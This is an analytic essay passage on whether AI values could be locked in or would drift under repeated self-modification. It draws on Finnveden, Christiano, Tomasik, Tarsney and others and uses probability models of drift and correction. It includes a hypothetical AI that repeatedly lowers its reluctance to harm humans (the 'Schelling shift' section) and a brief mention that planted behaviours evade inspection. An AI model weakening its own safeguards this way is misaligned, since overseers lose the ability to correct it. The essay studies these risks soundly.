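A founder's opinion helps preserve an institution's values only if somebody has to follow it. Pope Gregory IX, for example, knew what Francis of Assisi had wanted and overruled him. Finnveden and colleagues therefore consider an institution with undisputed military and economic dominance, whose loyal AIs outnumber everyone who might oppose it. If necessary, it could assign an AI to watch each person all the time.

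By one estimate, it cost about $10 an hour in 2022 to rent computing power roughly equal to that of a human brain. Using that much to watch one person day and night would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between six and 300 per decade. If the price fell a thousandfold, watching everyone would cost less than 1% of that output.

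They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. The institution could even let people vote to change its policies while making revolution impossible. But if the institution were protected against every rival, nobody outside it would have the power to correct a mistaken interpretation of the founders' goals.

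### Why values might drift anyway

Tomasik thinks preserving goals will probably be hard. The arguments for lock-in work best for a single AI with a clearly written goal. He considers it plausible that the future will instead contain a society of interacting AIs with no overall goal, much like today's economies and ecosystems. Such a society could form a world government, but that government's values would change as the society's membership changed.

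He also expects computers to make goals easier to edit. Some values are common to nearly all human cultures, presumably in part because human brains are similar and evolve slowly. An engineer can change a computer's goals and structure much faster. Unless people work hard to prevent it, AGI could therefore speed up drift, especially if competition rewards new designs. Exact copying doesn't prevent this, because people who can copy a system can usually edit it too.

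In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson raises the related objection that software never dies, but its values often change and it consistently rots. This is a good reply to the view that immortality is enough to keep values fixed. But software rots mainly because its surroundings change. A game from 1985 will still run exactly as it did if somebody simulates the old computer, though few people would want to run a bank on software from that year. An old system is fairly easy to preserve unchanged, but it is much harder to keep it useful, and therefore in charge.

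Hanson also argues that lasting lock-in would require some power to keep its own values stable and then impose them everywhere. He thinks the only scenario MacAskill mentions that comes close has a single AI improving itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world, and he is sceptical of such scenarios. Finnveden and colleagues instead imagine most of the world's powers agreeing to create a dominant institution. This could happen without one AI overtaking the rest, though it would take more agreement than the world has ever achieved.

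Eliminating competition might not stop drift either. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argues that human values came from harsh competition, and that creatures tend to drift when they have slack, meaning room to depart from what survival requires. An institution without rivals would have more slack than any government in history. It would need to prevent drift deliberately, because competitors would no longer punish it for changing.

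Tomasik's most general argument is that we shouldn't expect our generation's values to be the ones that last. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails have been getting longer and concludes that they always will. Someone who sees compassion growing over a few centuries and expects it to grow forever may be making the same mistake. Life has existed for billions of years, so it would be very surprising if the values of twenty-first-century humans were the ones that lasted for the next few billion.

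This is a good reason to start with a low probability, but later evidence could raise it. Most people who believe they have won the lottery are wrong, but someone who has checked her ticket against the winning numbers is probably right. If people today build the first minds that can be copied exactly, they will have a power no earlier generation had. But they would still need to show they could use it to preserve values, and their grandchildren may be much better at using it.

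### Could owners keep their influence?

Values could also persist if the people who held them kept their share of the world's resources. *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) starts with a deliberately simple model in which whoever controls resources this year also controls what those resources produce. If everyone reinvested everything, someone with 1% of the world's resources would expect to have 1% forever.

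The model fails today mainly because nobody can own the next generation of people. Parents have only limited influence over their children's values. Someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of the world's income, since most income goes to wages. Governments may tax or redistribute her wealth. She will also die, and it is hard to find managers who share her values exactly.

Christiano argues that intelligent machines could reverse this. Owners could probably eventually choose their machines' values. Someone with 1% of the capital would own about 1% of the machines, and so receive about 1% of the income from labour as well. If machines gained political representation, those that shared her values could help defend her property. She could also leave the property to a machine manager designed to share her values, and copies of that manager could continue indefinitely.

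Tomasik replies that investments don't all do equally well. Some people would buy shares in the next Google and others in the next Pets.com, an online shop that failed. Christiano answers that each owner's share would stay constant only in expectation. This is a much weaker claim, because it would hold even if 100 people each owned 1% of the world and one of them, chosen at random, ended up with everything. Each person's expected share would be 1%, but the values of 99 of them would no longer have any influence.

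The losses are also not necessarily random. Germany lost heavily in the Second World War partly because of its government's values. Countries may unite against whichever power is strongest, and a majority may vote to tax a rich minority. Tomasik also doubts that property rights would last, since almost every political institution that once looked secure has fallen, from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union.

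More seriously, the owners' values could change. A family that kept 1% of the world's wealth for a thousand years might spend it on things its founder would have hated. In Christiano's model, a set of values can keep its influence only if something else keeps the owners' values stable. He calls his conclusion plausible but far from certain, and warns that much of the influence could pass to machines with alien values. Even if he is right, only the owners' values would persist, because people who owned nothing would have no share to preserve.

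### From human history to machines

Instability in human history is weak evidence that AI values can't last, because some of its causes are biological. If every past government had fallen because its rulers died, we could infer little from the record about rulers that don't die. But the causes overlap, and immortal rulers can still lose wars. Removing one cause may only give another more time to take effect.

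The Franciscan case suggests that another cause of change would remain. Gregory IX reinterpreted the Rule only seven years after its approval. Many of the first friars were still alive and everybody had an accurate copy, so neither death nor copying errors can explain what happened. The Rule had been written for a small group of wanderers, but the friars wanted it to work for a large international order, and the pope had the power to make it do so. AIs would face the same problem if they had to apply today's goals to a civilisation spread across several planets.

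A stored copy of Francis could at least have answered the pope's question, so being able to copy minds would be an advantage. Being able to inspect them would be another, but the experiments with planted behaviours showed that inspection isn't yet reliable. Finnveden and colleagues hope that large numbers of AIs could eventually examine every part of a neural network. That hope seems reasonable, but human history provides no evidence about whether this would work.

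Human values may not remain stable without AI either. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Ivan interviews Hanson about his view that human culture is already drifting in a way that threatens civilisation. If Hanson is right, a civilisation that avoided AGI to protect its values might lose them anyway.

### Feasible, likely or desirable

Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that lock-in is feasible. They consider their arguments about preserving information and resisting disruption solid. They are less certain that people could build AIs with the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting, because they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. This is the weakest part of their case, and it concerns values most directly.

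They are most confident that a society on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, since it could give up growth and new technology altogether. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could last for trillions of years.

Whether anyone would do this is a separate question. Some dictators have wanted lasting control, and people with better motives might want a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. A very rich society could easily afford either. If AI made wars and changes of power happen much faster, leaders might also need more stability just to live out their lives. But rival powers would have to agree on what to preserve, and perhaps hardly anyone would create an institution they couldn't later change.

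Lock-in could also be terrible, depending on which values are locked in. It doesn't have to prevent all change. An institution could allow changes that come from voting or moral reflection and resist all others. This would suit people who want values to mature, but it would need much the same technology as a permanent dictatorship, as well as a reliable way to distinguish reflection from drift.

Finnveden and colleagues also point out that lock-in could happen gradually. A government might first make itself stable for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and become less willing to reconsider its values over time. There might be no particular day on which the values became permanent, so people who wanted to compare them with the reference values before lock-in might not know when their last chance was.

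## Probability models: what drift implies for long-run confidence

A small risk of losing one's values becomes a large risk if a civilisation takes it often enough. Yudkowsky's warning about a billion unproved self-modifications depends on the risk being what *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls "conditionally independent", meaning that each modification has its own chance of distorting the AI's goals and getting through one does not make the next safer.

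If the values have probability p of being lost at each step, given that they survived the earlier ones, the chance of keeping them through all n steps is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small.

| Risk per step | Chance of intact values after 1,000 steps | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.005% | Almost 0 |
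| 1 in a billion | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99% |

At a risk of one in a billion per step, the AI has about a 37% chance of keeping its values through a billion steps. A 99% chance requires a risk of about one in a hundred billion per step. Over 1,000 steps, a risk of one in 100,000 is enough for a 99% chance.

Yudkowsky overstated his case if he meant that any fixed risk, however small, would be fatal within a billion steps. But testing can't show that a risk is small enough to be safe. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300 billion trials without a failure to show that a risk was below one in a hundred billion. Yudkowsky also thought that someone content with a method that seemed 40% likely to work would never study it closely enough to discover that it was almost certain to fail.

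### Why the risks might not add up

The formula assumes that a long run of successes is no evidence about whether the next step will succeed. One commenter objected that a design either has a flaw or doesn't, so failures at different steps can't be independent.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI's method of modifying itself has a flaw that ruins its values in one modification out of ten, and a 90% chance that the method is perfectly sound. The risk at the first modification is 1%, but it falls with every success, because each success makes the flaw less likely. After ten successes, the probability of the flaw is about 4%, and the risk at the next modification is about 0.4%. The AI has about a 90% chance of keeping its values through 1,000 modifications. If the risk stayed at 1%, that chance would be about 0.004%.

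This is a good objection to the formula, but the example assumes that a sound method carries no risk. The same commenter conceded that a few successes are weak evidence about flaws that seldom cause trouble. An AI might also fail to notice its own flaw. If the flaw is in how it judges modifications, it may approve more flaws instead of fixing the first.

A system that improves itself can partly choose how many risky steps it takes. Benja Fallenstein, who worked on tiling agents, made this point to Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who doubted that the work on Löb's theorem was needed. Fallenstein imagined a copy of Steinhardt's brain, running on a computer, that tried to improve itself through billions of small changes, using careful human reasoning to decide which were safe. Fallenstein expected the copy either to end up with very different values (or stop working), or to realise how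 sure it had to be about each change and make far fewer of them.

An AI could also make fewer changes, and Salib thinks it might refuse to build successors at all. Many modifications, such as a faster way of multiplying numbers, probably carry almost no risk to its values. But replacing a thousand small changes with one redesign doesn't help if the redesign is as risky as all of them together, and an AI in a race with others may feel that it can't wait.

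The risk can also shrink from one step to the next. Another commenter gave an example in which it is 1% at the first step, 0.1% at the second, 0.01% at the third and so on. The chance of never failing is then

0.99 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × … ≈ 0.989

If an AI has a 1% risk of failing at the first step, and the risk falls tenfold at each later step, the total risk is about 1.1%, even over infinitely many steps. It can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001 + … = 0.0111…. In general, as long as no single step is certain to fail, an AI has some chance of never failing if and only if the sum of its risks is finite.

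If the risks were instead 1/100, 1/200, 1/300 and so on, their sum would grow without limit and the AI would eventually fail. But the sum grows so slowly that the AI would still have about an 81% chance of getting through a billion steps. A risk that shrinks this slowly may therefore be good enough in practice.

Nobody has shown that the risk per step would shrink. A more capable AI should be better at checking its work, but the successor it has to check will also be more capable. Pu and colleagues note that a revised method of improvement might relax its own criteria for accepting changes, which could make the risk grow. An AI might also stop reducing the risk once it seemed small enough, to save computing power. At a risk of one in ten billion per step, it would have about a 90% chance of keeping its values through a billion steps and practically no chance of keeping them through a trillion.

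### Steinhardt's martingale

Steinhardt thought there were ways to survive a billion steps without proving each one safe. He would first try using a martingale, a random sequence whose next value is on average equal to its present value, whatever has happened so far. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example. He wanted to balance any chance of moving towards failure with a chance of moving away from it.

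Other commenters asked what quantity would behave this way, and Fallenstein offered an example. A civilisation controls a share X of the universe's resources, where X is between 0 and 1. If X ever reaches 0, the civilisation ends and X stays at 0. Suppose the civilisation can always act so that its expected future share is at least as large as its current share.

1. By assumption, its expected share at any later time is at least X.
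2. Its share at that time will be 0 if it has failed and at most 1 if it hasn't. Its expected share therefore can't be greater than its chance of having survived.
3. So its chance of surviving until then is at least X.

This holds for every later time, and a civilisation that has failed can't recover, so the chance of never failing is also at least X. To apply this to an AI, Fallenstein replaced the share of resources with some measure of the AI's quality that reaches 0 only in a catastrophe. An AI with a starting quality of 0.9 would have at least a 90% chance of never failing, even if it took a billion risky steps.

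Fallenstein called this process a supermartingale, but Steinhardt pointed out that the correct term is submartingale. The expected value of a submartingale never falls, while that of a supermartingale never rises. (A supermartingale would suit a measure of danger, with 1 for failure and 0 for safety.)

The result is consistent with the formula (1 − p)^n, because that formula assumes a constant risk p and here the risk shrinks. For example, a gambler who starts with $9 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin until she has either $10 or nothing has a 90% chance of reaching $10. She usually gets there soon and stops, so the chance of ruin on any much later bet is tiny. A submartingale of this kind is one way to make the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

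Fallenstein thought the argument mostly restated the problem, since it doesn't explain how to build an AI whose expected quality never falls. Steinhardt replied that restating a problem can suggest a solution. For example, an AI might take a risk only if it expected to learn enough to reduce its later risks by at least as much.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't see where the statistical guarantee would come from. Testing could provide one, he said, only if each new situation was like an independent draw from the same source as the earlier ones. Otherwise every change of context would break the guarantee. Steinhardt answered, correctly, that some statistical tests don't need that assumption. He was also right that logical proof isn't the only possible basis for long-run confidence. But Yudkowsky's question still needs an answer, because somebody has to define the AI's quality and know how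 each modification affects it.

They also have to know this very precisely. If the expected quality could fall by even one millionth at each step, the guaranteed chance of survival after n steps would be 0.9 − n/1,000,000, which reaches zero after 900,000 steps.

Steinhardt had met a similar difficulty with robots in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, written with Tedrake. They looked for a function that measures how close a machine is to failure and doesn't rise on average. They explain that no such function exists if random disturbances continue even when the machine is close to its target. So they allowed the function to rise slightly on average at each step, which gives an upper bound on the risk of failure that increases with time. In one example, a controller balances a pendulum upright despite random disturbances. For a fairly wide range of starting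 positions, they showed that the chance of the pendulum leaning more than 30 degrees during an hour, or 360,000 steps, was less than one in 1,000.

This shows that a system can take hundreds of thousands of noisy steps with a small, proven total risk. But the part of the bound that comes from continuing disturbances grows in proportion to time, so a bound of one in 1,000 after an hour could guarantee nothing after 1,000 hours. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a broad class of properties that concern a system's behaviour over an unlimited time. All these methods start from equations for how the system changes and how much noise there is. Those equations are well known for a pendulum, but nobody has them for an AI's values.

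### Drift with and without correction

In the models so far, values are either intact or lost. But values could also change gradually, which Sahoo and colleagues consider the most insidious risk of self-improvement.

Suppose a single number measures how far an AI's values have moved from the reference values, and each modification changes it by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. If nothing corrects these changes, the number follows a random walk. The variances of the changes add up, so the standard deviation after n modifications is 0.01 × √n. After 10,000 modifications it is 1, which is 100 times the standard deviation for a single modification.

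Now suppose that something removes a tenth of the deviation at each step, before the next random change. Nine tenths of the old deviation remains, so the variance v stops growing when

v = 0.9²v + 0.01²

This gives a variance of about 0.00053 and a standard deviation of about 0.023, which will be the same after a billion steps. Fairly weak, imperfect corrections are therefore enough to stop drift from building up.

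Correction also limits the effect of steady pressure. If competition pushed an AI's values 0.01 in the same direction at every step, they would move by 100 over 10,000 steps without correction. If correction removed a tenth of the deviation at each step, they would settle 0.1 from where they started, because a tenth of 0.1 equals the 0.01 push.

Even if an AI keeps correcting its values, they will sometimes drift unusually far. Suppose it stops correcting them, and so loses them for good, if the deviation ever exceeds 0.1. If the random changes follow a normal distribution, the deviation would exceed 0.1 at about one step in 77,000 if correction never stopped, so an AI that took a billion steps would almost certainly lose its values. But if the limit were 0.2, the chance of reaching it in a billion steps would be less than one in a hundred million. Long-run safety can therefore depend on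 the limit, which nobody knows for real values.

The model also doesn't specify what corrects errors. Some probably correct themselves. An AI that became worse at planning, for example, would get worse results and have a reason to improve. But one commenter doubted that the same incentive would bring an AI back to a particular goal, because it could become just as good at pursuing a different one.

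Goertzel was more hopeful about very advanced AIs. In his blog post *Approximate Goal Preservation Under Recursive Self-Improvement* (2020), he acknowledged that small errors could compound until the goals were totally different, but tentatively concluded that the goals of an extremely powerful mind might remain "approximately invariant in spirit" through repeated self-modification. That would be reassuring only if the original goals survived until the AI became that powerful.

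The correction also has to refer to the original values. If each version only checks that its successor is close to itself, nothing returns the values to where they began, and they follow another random walk. Digital error correction could preserve a description of the original values perfectly, but an AI would still have to interpret it. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, also tries to allow endorsed changes, with systems that can improve themselves in unforeseen ways but preserve certain critical features. Somebody would have to decide which features are critical, which is much the same problem as choosing the reference values.

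### Schelling shifts

Drift could also speed up, because a change in an AI's values may make it more willing to change them again. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* calls this a Schelling shift. The name comes from Scott Alexander's essay on "Schelling fences", which are limits that people set in advance to avoid a slippery slope.

In the post's example, an AI notices that it could make decisions faster if it were a little less reluctant to hurt humans, because it would spend less time thinking about how they might be harmed. It is confident that it would still never hurt anyone with 95% of its current reluctance, so it allows itself a 5% reduction. The next version, being slightly less reluctant, judges the matter differently and allows itself another 5% reduction. That leaves 90.25% of the original reluctance, which is less than the first version would have accepted. If this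 continued, less than half would remain after 14 reductions.

We can represent a stronger form of this process by reversing the correction in the earlier model, so that each step increases the existing deviation by a tenth instead of reducing it by a tenth. A deviation of 0.01 then grows to more than 1 after 49 steps, even without new random changes. A random walk would typically take about 10,000 steps to get that far.

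Schelling shifts may be hard to notice because their effects can appear much later. In the post's example, an AI gradually comes to value humans because they are the most intelligent species on Earth. The change doesn't affect its behaviour until more intelligent aliens invade and the AI sides with them. A ban on changing the same value twice in a row wouldn't help much, since the second change might come ten versions later.

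One commenter thought this was a minor problem, because almost any AI would want to avoid value drift and could improve only its understanding of the world. The post's author replied that an AI of roughly human intelligence might mistakenly believe a small change was safe. That seems plausible, and an arms race might encourage developers to let it try. A fixed limit would help. If every version had to keep at least 95% of the first version's reluctance, the second reduction would break the rule. But this works only if later versions can't change the rule or what counts as reluctance.

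### How confident can anyone be in stability?

These models give very different forecasts, and nobody knows which one applies. Someone who has to make a forecast anyway should calculate the chance of success under each model and average the results.

Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the values have become stable, so that there is no further risk, and a 70% chance that every step carries a risk of one in 1,000. Her chance of intact values after 10,000 steps is

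0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.30003

The chance that the values last through every step is about 30%, almost all of which comes from the possibility that they are stable. Averaging the risks first would wrongly give a chance of about 0.09%, because it treats the average risk of 0.0007 per step as constant.

Increasing the risk under the second possibility tenfold, to one in 100, would hardly change the answer. But if she raised her credence in stability from 30% to 60%, the chance of intact values would double. Over a long enough period, she can't be much more confident that the values will survive than that they are stable.

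Over shorter periods, the rest of her view matters more. Her chance of intact values is about 93% after 100 steps and about 56% after 1,000. If she could confirm that the values were still intact after 1,000 steps, she should raise her credence in stability to about 54%.

Evidence from a short period also can't distinguish perfect stability from a very small risk. Suppose 10 percentage points of her 30% credence are for no risk and 20 are for a risk of one in a million per step. After 10,000 steps, her chance of intact values is still about 30%, but after ten million it is only about 10%. A claim about the very distant future therefore needs evidence about risks too small to notice today.

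In this calculation, values can be stable even if the civilisation changes. They could be stable because modification had stopped, because each version reliably corrected the last, or because somebody had locked them in. A risk of drift that shrinks quickly would have nearly the same effect as stability.

### The worth of shaping the far future

Longtermists believe that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how it affects the very distant future. This view is more plausible if those effects last. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models someone who tries to put the world into a better state, hoping it will stay there instead of staying in a worse one.

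Suppose someone tries to bring about a better state of the world. Later events can erase her influence, either by moving the world out of that state if she succeeded or by bringing it about anyway if she failed. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that her influence survives for t years is e^(−rt).

For values, the first kind of event would be drift away from good values, and the second would be a bad civilisation discovering them. If an AI modified itself once a year, with a one in 1,000 risk of failure each time, drift alone would make r about 0.001, and good starting values would last 1,000 years on average. If it modified itself every day with the same risk each time, they would last less than three years on average.

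Tarsney's main example is a choice between spending $1 million on public health in poor countries and spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. He assumes, very cautiously, that the second option reduces the chance of extinction over the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion. The second option is then the better choice only if r is below a threshold, which is about 0.000000012 per year if humanity stays on Earth and about 0.000135 per year if it settles other stars.

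The limits differ so much because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, so influence that lasts longer also affects a much larger civilisation. In parts of the model, a tenfold reduction in r makes the donation about 10,000 times as valuable. The limits also depend on Tarsney's other assumptions. With larger figures for the donation's effect and the future population, the limit for a civilisation that never leaves the solar system rises to about 0.006.

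Tarsney expects r to be higher for attempts to change values or institutions than for attempts to prevent extinction, because people could reverse such changes relatively easily, or make them later if the first attempt failed. This is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary campaign for better values will affect the distant future, but it is a weaker reason if the AI transition makes lock-in possible.

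Uncertainty about r makes the distant future more important than a single best guess would suggest. Suppose there is a 30% chance that nothing will ever erase an early influence and a 70% chance that r is 0.001. If civilisation lasts for 500 million years, the expected duration of the influence is about 150 million years. The 70% chance of drift contributes only 700 of those years. Even with a 1% chance of stability, the expected duration would be about five million years.

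Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about his own example. Suppose there is only a one in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, a one in 1,000 chance that r is as low as one in a million. The donation to reduce extinction risk would still be worth about 47 times as much as the health programme. But he worries that such reasoning lets a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh almost anything else. This worry is less serious for someone with a 30% credence in stable values, though she would still need good evidence for that figure and for her chance of improving those values.

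It also matters why values are stable, because an early improvement could vanish in a very stable world and still make an average difference in an unstable one. If a correction pulls every civilisation towards the same values, and each step removes a tenth of the remaining difference, only about 1% of an early advantage remains after 44 steps. But Tarsney points out that if a society's values follow a random walk, moving them one step in a good direction improves their expected position by one step at every later time. Later changes may still become so large that nobody could notice the benefit.

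### What still follows if drift is likely

If drift is likely, good starting values are still worth having, but their benefits should be counted only for as long as they are likely to last. Preventing extinction also still matters if a civilisation with drifting values would be worth having on average. Tarsney doubts that the expected value of survival would be close to zero even if civilisations wander between good and bad states, because the good and the bad would have to cancel out almost exactly. But if most of the values a civilisation might drift to would make its existence bad, preventing extinction could do harm in the long run. Someone who accepts value fragility may expect most drifted futures to be nearly worthless, and so would have less reason to care about survival after drift sets in.

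When drift is likely, reducing it can help more than improving the odds of a good start. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of starting with good values and then a one in 1,000 risk of losing them at each step. The expected number of steps with good values is about 500. Making the good start certain would raise this to 1,000. Reducing the risk per step to one in 10,000 would instead raise it to 5,000.

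This favours work on correction over further work on the starting values, at least once a good start is reasonably likely. But the same stability would help preserve bad values if the AI started with them. Developers would therefore want a form of correction that could also detect a bad start, and would want to test it while people could still overrule the AI.
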